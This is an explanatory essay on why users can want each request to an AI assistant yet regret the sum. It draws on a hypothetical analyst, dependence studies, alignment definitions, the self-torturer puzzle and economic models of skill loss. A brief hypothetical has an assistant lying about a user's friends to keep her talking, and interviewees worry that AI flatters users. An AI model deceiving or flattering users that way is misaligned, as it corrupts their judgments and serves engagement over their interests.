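# Requests a user wants one by one and regrets in sum: AI assistance, dependence and responsibility

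## What does it mean to want every request and regret the sum?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude answer requests one at a time, and people mostly judge each answer by whether it is what they asked for. A user can be content with every answer and still dislike their combined effect over a year. She may have lost a skill, come to rely on the assistant more than she would like, or let friendships lapse. Such cases are difficult for AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people want them to, because the usual explanations of a bad result do not apply. The system did not misunderstand her, lie to her or pursue some other aim at her expense.

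Take a hypothetical analyst called Mara, who has to write a report every week. In January she starts asking an assistant for the draft, which she checks, corrects and sends. Most evenings she also talks to it, about work, her sister or nothing much. The drafts are good, and the conversation is friendly and honest. By December she has sent about fifty reports she did not draft, and when the service goes down one morning, she sits in front of an empty page for two hours. She has seen her friends less than in any year she can remember. When a colleague asks whether she would do it again, she says she would not have chosen this, but she cannot name a request she should not have made.

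Mara is invented, but some users describe themselves in similar terms. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) collected written testimonies from 290 people in the United States, aged 18 to 25, who used a chatbot at least once a week. Of these, 74 agreed that they felt dependent on it. One programmer noticed their coding skills atrophy as they spent less time writing code and more time reviewing it. Another respondent turned to chatbots rather than people they knew. Those who felt dependent used chatbots several times a day and the others several times a week, but session length did not distinguish the two groups, which fits a harm that builds up over many small requests. The study did not test respondents' skills, and its sample does not represent young adults at large, so it shows that some people have this experience but not how common it is or how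 accurate their perceptions are.

### The terms, applied to Mara

Mara is the *principal*, the person on whose behalf the AI acts. Developers use the word more widely. *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how Anthropic wants its assistant Claude to behave, counts Anthropic and the businesses that build on Claude as principals, as well as the end user. In cases like Mara's, the principal is nearly always the user.

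An *endorsed request* is one that the principal sincerely wants fulfilled when she makes it, and that no one has deceived or pressured her into making. The condition about pressure excludes a fair amount of real use. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) describes "tokenmaxxing", a practice that rewards workers for using AI as much as possible whether or not the work improves. An analyst who delegates her reports because her manager counts her tokens has a complaint against her manager. The programmer in the study by Milton and colleagues, who also mentioned a general pressure to move faster, is a borderline case. Mara is under no such pressure. Her request is endorsed because she wants the draft on Thursday, even if she has not considered the year ahead and approved of it.

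The *cumulative effect* is the change that the fulfilled requests together make in her life. *Regret* is her later judgment that she would rather the whole run had gone otherwise. Mara regrets the year as a whole, whereas some users in *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, regretted a particular message. They had sent a message that the assistant drafted, often to a partner or relative, and then wrote things like "it wasn't me".

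Mara's fifty requests over the year are connected because fulfilling one can change her later abilities, wants or circumstances. This change is the request's *carry-over effect*. When she doesn't draft a report herself, she misses a week of practice, so the next report is a little harder to start and asking for help is a little more attractive. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), on intimate relationships with conversational AI, describes a social version. The AI is always available and attentive, so it becomes the easiest place to take an emotional need, and users gradually learn to bypass other people, whose responses are slower and less predictable. An interviewee in *Generative Confidants* (2026), on people who use AI for emotional support, described a loop in which using the system isolates the person, who then turns to it more. Both works rely on participants' own accounts, which are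 good evidence of how the process feels but weak evidence that the AI caused it.

Carry-over effects are the reason to care about the assistant's *policy*, the rule by which it answers the whole run of requests, rather than any one answer. One policy is to draft every report Mara asks for. Another is to do the same but ask her every second month whether she wants to write the next one herself and get comments on it. The two policies produce identical answers in most weeks, but by December they could leave her with quite different abilities.

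### Four harms that can come apart

Mara's complaint includes several problems. *Deskilling* is losing an ability, or failing to acquire it, because the AI does the work that would have exercised it. *Dependence* is difficulty functioning without the AI, practically or emotionally, and becomes apparent when the service is down. *Isolation* is a loss of contact with other people, which can happen with or without a loss of skill. *Compulsive use* is a failure to control the habit, so that the user keeps using the AI more than she wants to on reflection.

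Deskilling is the hardest of these to put a date on. Neither Mara nor anyone else could say in which week she stopped being able to write a report. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) treats deskilling as a gradual process and a matter of degree, in which a skill partly atrophies as a person practises it less.

Dependence also varies in degree. Sharma and colleagues grade it from habitual checking and mild discomfort, through difficulty functioning without the AI, to an inability to get through the day. Mara's two hours in front of the page put her somewhere in the middle. A person can also be dependent without having lost the skill. One respondent told Milton and colleagues that they felt almost helpless without a chatbot, though they knew "logically" that they could learn new things without it.

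Researchers have not settled on a way to measure dependence. The 74 respondents who called themselves dependent did not, on average, score as dependent on existing questionnaires, and their median answer was on the disagree side even for the statement "I rely too much on AI chatbots". Milton and colleagues conclude that scales modelled on substance dependence may not measure what these users mean by "dependent". That seems plausible, but another possible explanation is that some young people say "dependent" when they mean they use something a lot and find it handy.

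Compulsive use is a weaker condition than addiction. Chalkidis and Søgaard adopt a definition of addiction that requires a recurrent failure to control the behaviour and its continuation despite significant negative consequences. They note that neither of the standard diagnostic manuals, the ICD and the DSM, recognises addiction to generative AI as a formal diagnosis. Mara's use meets the weaker condition because, when she thought it over in October, she wanted fewer evenings with the assistant but kept opening it anyway. Her requests on those evenings could still be endorsed ones, because she wanted the conversation when she started it.

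### When a lost skill is not a loss

Losing a skill is not always harmful. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who loses the ability to navigate by the stars but gains access to GPS. On their account, she is no less empowered. They call a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically hers, or her actions do not fit her values. Losing a skill therefore disempowers someone only if the skill was integral to seeing her situation accurately, judging it by her own values, or acting on them.

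Which side of this line Mara falls on depends on what writing did for her. If drafting a report only meant putting agreed figures into the house style, the assistant is like a GPS for her, and she can let the skill go. Many analysts would say that drafting is also how they find out when the figures do not support the conclusion. If that is true of Mara, she has lost part of her ability to tell whether the reports she signs are right, and her corrections to the assistant's drafts will become less useful each month.

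In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) make a related distinction between narrow and broad deskilling. Getting slower at mental arithmetic from using a calculator is narrow deskilling. The tool is highly reliable, the skill is well defined, and errors usually do little harm. Language models could cause broad deskilling, across writing, critical reasoning, judgment and the handling of emotions. Ibrahim and colleagues think this is worse because the models are not yet reliably correct across those domains, and because the capacities are foundational, so a decline in one also affects tasks for which the AI was never used. The first reason will weaken as models improve. The second would hold even if a model made no mistakes, and it is the one that matters for Mara, whose drafts were good all along.

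A defender of the assistant might ask what Mara has lost if she and the assistant together write as well as she ever did, perhaps better. Chalkidis and Søgaard cite the "extended mind" view of the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, which counts a tool as part of a person's cognitive system if she has reliably integrated it into her thinking. But Mara can't ensure that the assistant stays reliable, because she does not own it. Its provider can change it, raise its price or fail to keep it running, as happened that one morning.

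The GPS test also leaves out regret, because it tests only for disempowerment. A sailor who loved finding her way by the stars might regret giving that up for GPS. Chalkidis and Søgaard list losing the meaning people find in mastering a skill as a separate harm from losing the skill itself. Whether a loss passes the test therefore doesn't determine whether a user will regret it. A decline in skill is a reason to find out what the user thinks of it, but it doesn't show that she regrets it.

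### Cases that look similar

A single harmful request can also end in regret. Suppose Mara had asked for a crash diet and made herself ill by following it. All of the harm would come from one answer, and anyone reading that answer could object to it.

Ibrahim and colleagues draw a distinction that helps separate Mara's case from the more common worry about bad advice. They use *overreliance* for a failure in a particular instance, as when a user accepts a wrong output or delegates something she should not have. Their examples include lawyers who filed a court brief that cited six non-existent cases. *Overdependence* is a pattern over time, in which a person substitutes the system for her own judgment and learning on tasks she could do herself. Either can contribute to the other or occur alone. Mara's use of AI for her reports is overdependence without overreliance, since she checked the drafts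 and they were sound.

Deception would change the case too. If the assistant had lied to keep Mara talking, by telling her that her friends did not appreciate her, her later requests would no longer be endorsed, and the complaint would be about the lie. Twelve of the interviewees in *Generative Confidants* had a similar worry, that generative AI tends to tell people what they want to hear.

Mara's regret also differs from that of someone who took one gamble and lost. If she had put her savings into a restaurant after hearing sound advice about the odds, and the restaurant had failed, she would regret a decision whose risk she could see when she made it. But she could not see any single evening with the assistant adding to the risk to her friendships. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* makes a similar point about skills, saying that their decline is gradual and not immediately visible,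 and that everyday use makes it normal.

Sharma and colleagues come close to Mara's case when they argue that repeated instances of disempowerment compound, much as people can lose themselves for decades in a relationship. But each instance they have in mind already involves a distorted belief or inauthentic choice, while none of Mara's requests does. Her case is idealised, and most real regret will have mixed causes, because real assistants make errors and flatter users. The idealised case is still worth studying because eliminating errors and flattery would not prevent the regret it describes.

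### Was the assistant aligned with her?

The assistant may well have been aligned, on one influential definition. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, Paul Christiano (2018) calls an AI, A, aligned with its operator, H, when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." He also called this property *intent alignment* in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan. The definition concerns the assistant's motives, not its knowledge or ability. An aligned assistant can therefore misread an instruction or overlook a side effect, and teaching it more about H makes it better at its job but no more aligned.

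Christiano makes this more precise with a distinction from the philosophy of language. Suppose A thinks that H likes apples and goes to the shop to buy some, when H really prefers oranges. Read *de dicto*, "A is trying to do what H wants" is true, because A means to do whatever H wants. Read *de re*, the sentence is about the particular thing H wants, oranges, and it is false because A is not trying to buy them. Christiano intends the de dicto reading, so A counts as aligned. He grants that the de re reading would be defensible, but he likes it less because it brings in many problems that he considers less urgent and likely to need quite different techniques.

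Mara's case is stranger than the fruit example because she got what she asked for and wanted with each of fifty reports. Judged one report at a time, the sentence is true on both readings. But if what she in fact wanted over the year was to get through her workload and still be able to write, the de re reading fails for the year as a whole. Whether the de dicto reading holds depends on whether "what H wants" covers the year, which the definition does not specify. Christiano acknowledged that this phrase was even more problematic than "trying", which is itself hard to apply to a machine, and he made clarifying it part of the work of alignment. He also expected an aligned AI to ask about apples and oranges when the choice seemed important enough, it was unsure enough of its guess, and the question was not too annoying. An assistant that treats each report as a separate task has no occasion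 to ask what Mara wants over the year.

Anthropic's constitution distinguishes helpfulness from naive instruction-following and says it should reflect care for people's "deep interests and intentions". It also says Claude should treat users as intelligent adults who can determine what is good for them. These two aims conflict in Mara's case, because practice may have been in her deep interest but delegating was her decision.

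Mara's case raises two questions. The first concerns *request-by-request evaluation*, in which developers score each answer alone and take the user's abilities, habits and circumstances at that moment as given. Every answer Mara received would pass, so does this method miss the pattern altogether, or does it only need better information about her? The second question is who is responsible for the overall result. Mara made the requests, the assistant fulfilled them, and a company built the assistant and set the terms on which she used it, but nobody in the story chose the year's overall pattern of use.

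## How can each step be worth taking when the whole is not?

Mara chose each part of her year, and each choice looked sound when she made it, but nobody chose the overall pattern. We can score her year on a single scale with no delegated reports, then with one, then two, and so on up to fifty. If the year with fifty scores lower than the year with none, the score must have fallen at some step, so at least one report made her year worse. If every request really was worth making, then either she did not use one scale throughout, or she is making a different comparison in December.

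The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* uses the term "dynamic choice problem" for a series of choices that each seem to serve a person's concerns but together serve them badly. Philosophers and economists have described several ways such problems arise, and four could fit a user like Mara. She may be unable to feel the loss from any one step, or she may give the present too much weight when the moment comes. The assistant may make unaided work harder for her merely by being available. Or she may foresee the whole loss and accept it. Any of the four could leave her in the same position in December, but her regret would mean something different in each case.

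### Steps too small to feel

The philosopher Warren Quinn invented the standard example, which White (2015) quotes in full in *The Problem of Self-Torture*. A man, the "self-torturer", agrees to carry a device that passes electric current through his body. It has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000, and each step adds so little current that he cannot feel the difference. Each week he may try out the settings before choosing whether to stay at his current one or move up by one. Each move up earns him $10,000, and he may never move down. At setting 1,000 he would have $10 million but be in so much pain that he would gladly give the money back to be rid of the device.

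His preferences form a loop. He prefers setting 1 to setting 0 because he feels no worse and has $10,000 more. For the same reason he prefers 2 to 1, 3 to 2, and so on up to 1,000 over 999. But he also prefers 0 to 1,000. Preferences are *transitive* if preferring x to y and y to z always goes with preferring x to z. If his were transitive, he would prefer 1,000 to 0. They are not, so he cannot rank the settings from best to worst, and there is no single scale for the bookkeeping argument to use.

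Quinn thought most people resemble this man in some way, since one more bite of food never makes anyone look fatter but many bites do. In *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, Portmore describes a smoker who would always rather smoke one more cigarette before quitting, but would rather quit now than never quit. Mara's evenings with the assistant have this structure too, since she could not name any one evening that made her lose a friend.

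Quinn's solution is for the man to choose a stopping point at the outset that offers a tolerable mix of pain and money, say 300, and to stop there even though 301 will then look better. As White reports Quinn's view, the man should still follow a reasonable strategy if it correctly anticipated all the facts, including his own later preferences. Only new information could justify abandoning it, and at 300 he learns nothing new, because he always knew he would want to go on. Another philosopher, Michael Bratman, gives a different reason for sticking to the plan, which is that abandoning a plan is irrational if one can foresee regretting it. On his account, the man should foresee regret because the plan is his best protection against going all the way up.

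White objects that this cannot be the full explanation. Suppose the man never makes a plan, trusts himself to stop in time, and ends up at 1,000. He has plainly gone wrong, although he has broken no plan. Mara is in the same position, since she never decided how many reports to delegate. Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman, whose account White also discusses, place the error in the pattern of choices. They argue that a relatively pain-free life is a vague goal and that no single refusal was necessary for reaching it, so the whole series can be irrational even if no step in it was. White agrees that the pattern matters but thinks that something must also justify stopping at a particular time. He proposes judging the man by the plans he could reasonably have adopted, whether or not he adopted one. For Mara, such a plan might be to write every fourth report herself. She would then have had reason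 to follow some plan like this in June, even though she had never thought of one.

The blog post *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2011) denies that the loop is reasonable. Two experiences can differ even when a person cannot tell them apart. If each setting felt exactly like the next, setting 0 would feel exactly like setting 1,000, which it does not. Some steps must therefore hurt more than the ones before, although the man cannot tell which. An increase too small to notice may still matter a good deal if it lasts for years. If pain and money can be compared on a common scale, one setting offers the best trade-off between them, and the next one up only looks better. The man is then uncertain in the ordinary way about which setting is best, and he should stop at his best guess.

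Readers defended Quinn in the post's comments. One of them, Joe Rachiele, argued that the man in Quinn's example is indifferent between two settings whenever he notices no difference in pain, so his preferences form a loop. Rachiele added that knowing which setting is objectively best does not settle what the man should do given the preferences he has. The post's author replied that such preferences could not track anything of value and that the man is rationally required to revise them, and neither side conceded. Portmore offers a solution that does not depend on the author's view. He grants the looping preferences but argues that at some settings the man could move up only by responding badly to his reasons, so moving up is not what he ought to do, even if he would prefer the result.

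The dispute is hard to settle because it is unclear what an unfelt difference in pain would be. Mara's skill is an easier case because it is an ability, not a sensation, and a missed week of practice can reduce it whether or not she notices. If she regrets the lost skill, the bookkeeping argument probably applies after all, and some of the fifty reports did her more harm than good, though nobody could have told her which. Friendships are closer to Quinn's case, since a friend who does not notice one missed evening has arguably lost nothing.

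Mara also had no way to find out in January what December would be like, whereas Quinn's self-torturer can try setting 1,000 in the first week and knows from then on where he is heading. If her trouble was that the steps were too small to feel, her regret gives her information that no single week could have provided.

### A different weight on the day

Mara could run into trouble even if she foresaw every loss exactly, because of *present bias*, which means giving extra weight to what happens now over everything that happens later. Suppose an evening with the assistant is worth 10 to her while it lasts but leaves her 15 worse off later, because she did not ring a friend, and that she gives everything later a weight of 0.6. On Thursday evening, the benefit counts in full and the loss counts as 0.6 × 15 = 9, so opening the assistant is worth 10 − 9 = +1. On the Sunday before, the benefit and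 the loss are both in the future, so the same evening is worth 0.6 × (10 − 15) = −3. She therefore sincerely plans on Sunday to ring her friend on Thursday, but when Thursday comes she just as sincerely wants the assistant.

With a later loss of 15 and a weight of 0.6, she reverses her plan when the benefit is between 9 and 15. Below 9 she keeps to her plan, and above 15 she plans on the evening from the start. The reversal happens only if the weight she gives an outcome drops sharply between now and the near future. If she instead discounted future values by the same percentage for every week of delay, she might still prefer to have things soon, but the passing of time would never change how she ranks two given options.

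According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, experiments suggest that people and other animals often value rewards in this way, preferring a small reward to a larger, later one once the small one is close enough. The entry describes a person who never gives up her intention to save for retirement but, at each opportunity, prefers one more trivial indulgence before she starts. She may end up with a very different life from the one she wanted. The same can happen to Mara with her evenings. Each of fifty Thursdays was worth +1 to her when she decided, but if she counts all dates equally, each one lost her 5, for a total loss of 250.

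She resolved in October to cut down on the evenings and then broke that resolution, which is better evidence of present bias than her regret. Regret alone would not show it, because by December the pleasant evenings are over and she is still dealing with the consequences, so she might regret even an evening worth 20, which she would have planned for in advance. She made no such resolution about her reports, so present bias explains the evenings better than it explains the lost skill.

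Another sign would be a willingness to restrict her own later choices. On Sunday, Mara would give up anything worth less than 3 on this scale for a lock that kept the assistant closed on Thursday, but only if she expected to give in without it. A user who believes next Thursday will be different sees no need for the lock, and she can go on believing this for a year.

### The cost of having the option

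Fudenberg and Levine (2026), in *Taking the Easy Way Out*, argue that an assistant could harm Mara even if she never opened it, which could not happen if present bias were the only problem. They model a junior researcher for whom resisting temptation takes effort, and the stronger the temptation, the more effort it takes.

In each period the researcher chooses between a short project, which yields a payoff of 1 immediately if it succeeds, and a long project, which yields more but only in the next period. While her skill is low, AI improves her chance of success on either project, but she can reach high skill, where success is certain, only by working without AI. When she passes up an immediate payoff, she bears a self-control cost that grows with the square of the gap between the best immediate payoff available and the one she takes.

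Suppose that low-skilled work succeeds with a chance of 0.5 without AI and 0.8 with it. Let success on the long project be worth 1.5 in today's terms, and let the self-control cost be 0.7 times the squared gap. The formulas in Fudenberg and Levine's payoff table then give these values for one period of low-skilled work:

| Project and method | Before AI is available | Once AI is available |
|---|---|---|
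| Short project, unaided | 0.500 | 0.437 |
| Long project, unaided | 0.575 | 0.302 |
| Short project, with AI | – | 0.800 |
| Long project, with AI | – | 0.752 |

Before AI is available, the best immediate payoff she can expect is 0.5, from the short project. The long project is worth 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75, minus 0.7 × 0.5² = 0.175 for the self-control it takes to resist the short one. That leaves 0.575, so she chooses the long project. Once AI is available, the best immediate payoff she can expect rises to 0.8. The long project done unaided has the same chance of success and the same reward as before, but the deduction for self-control grows to 0.7 × 0.8² = 0.448, which leaves only 0.302.

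Her next choice depends on her patience, because unaided work also leads to high skill, which with these numbers is worth 1 in every later period. If her discount factor, the weight she gives the next period relative to this one, is below about 0.645, she gives up the long project and lets AI do the short one every period, so her skill stays low. Fudenberg and Levine call this *discouragement*.

If she is more patient than that, she works without AI for the sake of the skill. But she now does the short project, because 0.437 is greater than 0.302, whereas before AI she would have done the long one. In this effect, called *reversal*, AI changes which project she does even though she never uses it.

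A researcher who finds temptation easier to resist may stay with the long project for its larger reward but hand it to AI and miss the practice. The paper calls this *blowing off*. If the self-control cost is 0.3 times the squared gap, for instance, she does this whenever her discount factor is below about 0.70.

Their last effect, *encouragement*, goes the other way, with AI leading the researcher to acquire a skill she would otherwise have done without. She might do without it because skill brings temptation too. A highly skilled researcher can always get a certain 1 immediately, so the long project takes more self-control. Suppose the long project is worth 4 and the self-control cost is 3.6 times the squared gap. Without AI, staying low-skilled and doing long projects is worth 2 − 0.9 = 1.1 a period, while high skill is worth only 1, so she does not acquire it. With AI available, the more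 tempting option makes the long project harder to stick to, and the best she can get by staying low-skilled falls to 3.2 − 2.304 = 0.896. High skill is still worth 1, which is now the better option, so a sufficiently patient researcher works unaided to reach it. She ends up more skilled but worse off, with 1 a period instead of the 1.1 she had before AI.

The model also gives a case in which every step is worth taking and the whole is not. With the numbers in the table and a discount factor of 0.6, the researcher's average value over time without AI is 0.4 × 0.575 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.83. With AI available, her best choice is to use it for the short project every time, which gives her 0.8. Each use is the best option open to her when she makes it, but she would have been better off if AI had never arrived. The bookkeeping argument does not apply here, because she can decline to use AI but cannot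 return to a situation in which it is unavailable.

The reversal occurs only if each further bit of temptation is harder to resist than the last. If the self-control cost grew in proportion to the gap, the arrival of AI would lower the value of both unaided projects by the same 0.21 and leave their order unchanged. Fudenberg and Levine point out this dependence, but their model includes no estimate of how steeply the difficulty rises for real users. A blank page is plausibly harder to face when a finished draft is one click away, but the added difficulty may not be large enough to change what people work on.

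If Mara's problem is that self-control takes effort, she may regret having the assistant on her screen more than any request she made of it. She might pay for a lock, as she might if she were present-biased. But she would also want the lock for weeks when she knew she would write the report herself, which would distinguish this problem from present bias.

### Losing a skill with full foresight

In the last of the four explanations, Mara sees everything coming and resisting costs her nothing. Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, model someone who chooses how much of a worker's job to give to AI, knowing exactly how much skill this will cost. Two equations describe the worker's output and the change in her skill:

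output = (1 − u)S + (α + βS − γu)u

change in skill = κS̄(1 − u) − κS

Here u is the intensity of AI use, from 0 to 1, and S is the worker's skill, which equals what she would produce without AI. The first term of the output equation is her own contribution, which shrinks as she delegates more. In the second term, α is the gain from work that AI does equally well for anyone, and βS is the gain that depends on her judgment. The γ term reduces the gain from AI as usage rises, since people delegate the easiest tasks first. In the skill equation, S̄ is her full potential and κ is the speed at which she learns and forgets. Skill settles at S̄(1 − u), where the two parts of that equation balance, so an analyst who uses AI for half her time ends up with half her potential skill.

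The mathematics is simplest when β = 1, the skill-neutral case, in which AI adds the same amount whatever the worker's skill. Suppose the learning rate κ is 0.3, full skill S̄ is 1, and α and γ are both 1. Suppose also that the worker chooses for herself with a discount rate of 0.1, so that output a year away counts for roughly a tenth less than output today. A little more use raises her current output at a rate of 1 − 2u, but it lowers her skill at a rate of 0.3. Each unit of skill is worth 1/(0.1 + 0.3) = 2.5 to her over time, so the loss is 0.3 × 2.5 = 0.75. Gain and loss are equal at u = 0.125, so she gives AI an eighth of her work.

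Her output jumps from 1 to 1.109 on the first day. Her skill then gradually declines towards 0.875, and her output falls with it. After about 6.9 periods (years in the paper's examples), she produces less than she did before AI, and her output finally settles at 0.984. Discounted to the first day, her output is still worth more with AI (10.156) than without it (10), because the gains come before the permanent loss. Adopting AI was therefore the right choice by her own standards.

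Caosun and Aral call this loss privately optimal because the person who chooses it also bears it, knows the whole path, and prefers that path to going without AI. With these parameters, she adopts AI and has a long-run loss whenever α is between 0.75 and 1.25. Below that range AI is not worth using, and above it the gain permanently outweighs the lost skill. The loss is less than 2% of output in the worked case, and Caosun and Aral say it is typically small.

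Ten years later, such a worker may describe her choice differently depending on how she is asked. If she looks only ahead, her remaining output is worth about 9.85 and would be worth 10 with her full skill, so she would truthfully say that she wishes she had the skill back. She might also truthfully say that she would make the same choice again, because the better early years outweighed the loss. A survey that recorded only the first answer would count her as regretting her choice.

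Caosun and Aral call the loss an *augmentation trap* when it leaves the worker worse off over her lifetime, by her own standards, than if AI had never been adopted. A worker who sets her own usage and counts everything that matters to her cannot fall into it, since she could have chosen no AI. The trap can arise only if someone else makes the choice or it is made with other aims. Suppose a manager sets Mara's usage and cares more about this year's output than she does. In the worked case, Mara falls into the trap once the manager's discount rate exceeds 0.3. One of Caosun and Aral's examples is a manager with a three-year tenure and a rate of 0.33, which in this case would be just enough to leave her worse off.

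Mara might also value her skill for reasons that do not appear in the firm's output, such as its appeal to other employers or the pleasure of understanding things. If the firm ignores these and sets her AI use at an eighth, she is in the trap if her skill is worth more than one sixth of a unit per period to her outside the job. At one sixth, she would have chosen to use AI half as much as the firm has her use it.

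Present bias could lead Mara into the trap as a bad manager would, even though she sets her own AI usage. This happens if she decides each week using a discount rate above 0.3 but judges her life by a rate of 0.1. Caosun and Aral allow for something like this when they mention workers whose hopes of promotion lead them to use AI more than is good for their long-run development. Their guarantee for workers who choose for themselves therefore covers only those who decide using the same discount rate they would later use to judge the result.

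*Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) describes a similar loss with a somewhat different cause. In its model, people choose how much effort to make, and effort builds skill. More AI assistance raises output at any fixed level of skill but reduces effort, so people end up less skilled. The paper compares this to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI raises a skilled analyst's output from 10 to 11 and an unskilled analyst's from 6 to 8. If relying on AI turns the skilled analyst into an unskilled one, her output falls from 10 to 8. Yet anyone who took her skill as given each week would count every week as a gain. The paper reports that most of its findings also hold when people look ahead.

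Mara's job is close to one of Caosun and Aral's examples. They list entry-level financial analysis with AI drafting among the uses that raise output at first and lower it in the long run, though they offer this as an illustration and did not measure it. Their model also assumes that using AI always reduces skill on balance, which excludes tools that teach and new abilities that users may gain in place of old ones. Experiments are needed to test how well that assumption fits real use.

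### Which of these involve a mistake?

Present bias is the clearest case of a mistake. Mara breaks a plan she made knowing the same facts, and afterwards she agrees with the plan. Even this is a mistake only if her judgment on Sunday should count for more than her judgment on Thursday. One reason to think it should is that on Sunday she gives the evening and its drawbacks equal weight, while on Thursday she gives more weight to whichever comes first.

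When the effect of each step is too small to notice, the answer depends on whether undetectable differences still matter. If they do, the user misjudged some of the steps. If they do not, she can only have gone wrong in the series as a whole, and she is right that no single request was a mistake.

Nobody makes a mistake in the other two models. Fudenberg and Levine's researcher always takes the best option available, but the change in her options harms her. Caosun and Aral's worker gets exactly the trade-off she expected, unless someone else chooses it for her. A user can therefore regret the year as a whole even though she judged every request correctly.

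This affects how much it would help to tell Mara more. If she cannot feel the difference each step makes, a test of her unaided writing every few months would help. If she is present-biased, she already knows on Sunday what the assistant could tell her. In Caosun and Aral's model, information about skill loss changes nothing, because the person choosing has already taken it into account.

Real users will rarely fit one model neatly. Mara's broken October resolution suggests present bias in the evenings. She did not expect to sit in front of an empty page for two hours, which suggests that she lacked full foresight about her reports and that the loss was too gradual for her to notice.

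### Can the skill come back?

The man in Quinn's example can never turn the device's dial down, but a writer can always write the next report herself. How bad Mara's year was therefore depends partly on how much skill she can recover and how fast. In Caosun and Aral's model, people are certain to recover lost skill once they resume unaided practice. With a learning rate of 0.3, half of it returns in about 2.3 years.

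But the model also explains why a worker might never resume it. In the skill-neutral case, the best amount of AI use is the same at every level of skill, so losing some skill gives her no reason to cut back. When β is below 1, AI helps less skilled workers more, so a worker who loses skill by relying on AI can find it even more attractive. If this effect is strong enough, workers who start below a certain threshold lose all their skill, while those who start above it reach their full potential. In one example, full skill is 5 and the threshold is about 1.67. A slightly more impatient manager raises the threshold, which can be enough to put a worker below it.

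Other people's choices can make the return harder still. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) models people who work either unaided, earning what their own skill is worth, or with AI, earning a fixed benefit. From time to time, each person looks at a peer and tends to copy that peer if the peer earns more, without looking ahead. Someone who gives up AI because a skilled colleague is doing well starts again with her own eroded skill.

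In this model, expert work earns 1. In the simplest version, a population of experts adopts AI only if AI earns more than that. Once everyone relies on AI, what it earns has to fall to about 0.32 before the population returns to unaided work. Between those two values, either way of working can sustain itself, so a population may stay with AI even though experts would earn up to three times as much. People who try to go back start with almost no skill, and many give up before they have relearned enough for others to copy them.

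Lambiotte finds that doubling the speed of relearning raises the point of return from 0.32 to 0.49, while changing the speed of forgetting has no effect on it. Faster forgetting does make it easier to tip a population into dependence. With an AI benefit of 0.6, the share of users needed to tip the population falls from 71% to 48% when skills erode four times as fast.

A temporary advantage can also have a lasting effect. In simulations that included some random experimentation, Lambiotte temporarily doubled the benefit of AI from 0.6 to 1.2, as a period of low prices might, then returned it to 0.6. None of the simulated populations stayed at high AI use after a boost of 15 time units, while all of them did after a boost of 17, which is roughly four months if people reconsider their use about once a week. The model has not been fitted to data, so the exact figures mean little, but it shows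 that a skill can be recoverable for each person and still not return in the group.

Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026), in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, consider a stronger kind of irreversibility. They model two broad abilities, reasoning in new situations and knowledge built up through learning, each of which affects how the other develops. AI can strengthen or weaken these links. If it weakens the contribution of reasoning to knowledge far enough, the model no longer has the stable level of ability at which people would otherwise settle, so they have no such level to return to. This result depends on the form they chose for AI's influence, and they call irreversible decline "a modeling hypothesis and an open empirical question". They note that existing studies mostly cover immediate performance and short-term retention and do not establish a decline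 that persists after the AI is gone.

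## What happens to skill when an AI does the work?

Caosun and Aral assume in their model that using AI always reduces people's skill on balance. Several experiments and field studies bear on that assumption, but they measured three different effects. People may do worse work just after they lose the tool, even though their ability is intact. They may fail to learn something because the AI did the part that would have taught them. Or they may lose a skill they already had. Mara could write a report in January, so her complaint in December is about losing a skill. Most of the randomised experiments measured one of the first two effects, and the evidence on people in her position is weaker.

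### Just after the tool disappears

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 US adults recruited online. In the first, participants worked on 15 fraction problems, and one group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The researchers had given GPT-5 each problem and its solution in advance, so a participant could type "answer?" and get the correct answer. They then removed the assistant without warning, and both groups did the same last three problems alone.

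Participants could skip any problem. Their pay did not depend on how many they solved, and wrong answers had no penalty, so the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up. The second experiment repeated the first with a better design. The third used reading comprehension questions, five with the assistant and then three without. Each experiment took about 15 minutes.

| Experiment | People analysed | Unaided problems solved (AI group / control) | Unaided problems skipped (AI group / control) |
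|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first result probably overstates the effect. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but weak participants in the AI group could pass that filter by copying answers. In the second experiment, the researchers based exclusions on a short unaided pretest that everyone took. The gap in problems solved fell from 17 percentage points to 6, or from 0.45 to 0.20 standard deviations, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

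In each experiment, giving up could explain only about half of the drop in problems solved, even if participants would have solved every extra problem they skipped. The rest of the drop came from wrong answers.

Liu and colleagues also asked the AI group in the second experiment how they had used the assistant. The 61% who mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the test problems. The 27% who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as the control group's 77%. These groups had done about equally well on the pretest, but participants chose how to use the assistant, so the comparison does not show that asking for answers lowered their scores. The remaining 12%, who said they never used it, solved 89%, well above the control group, who had also worked alone. They were presumably more motivated or more able in some way that three easy pretest problems did not detect, and the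 people who asked for answers may have been less so.

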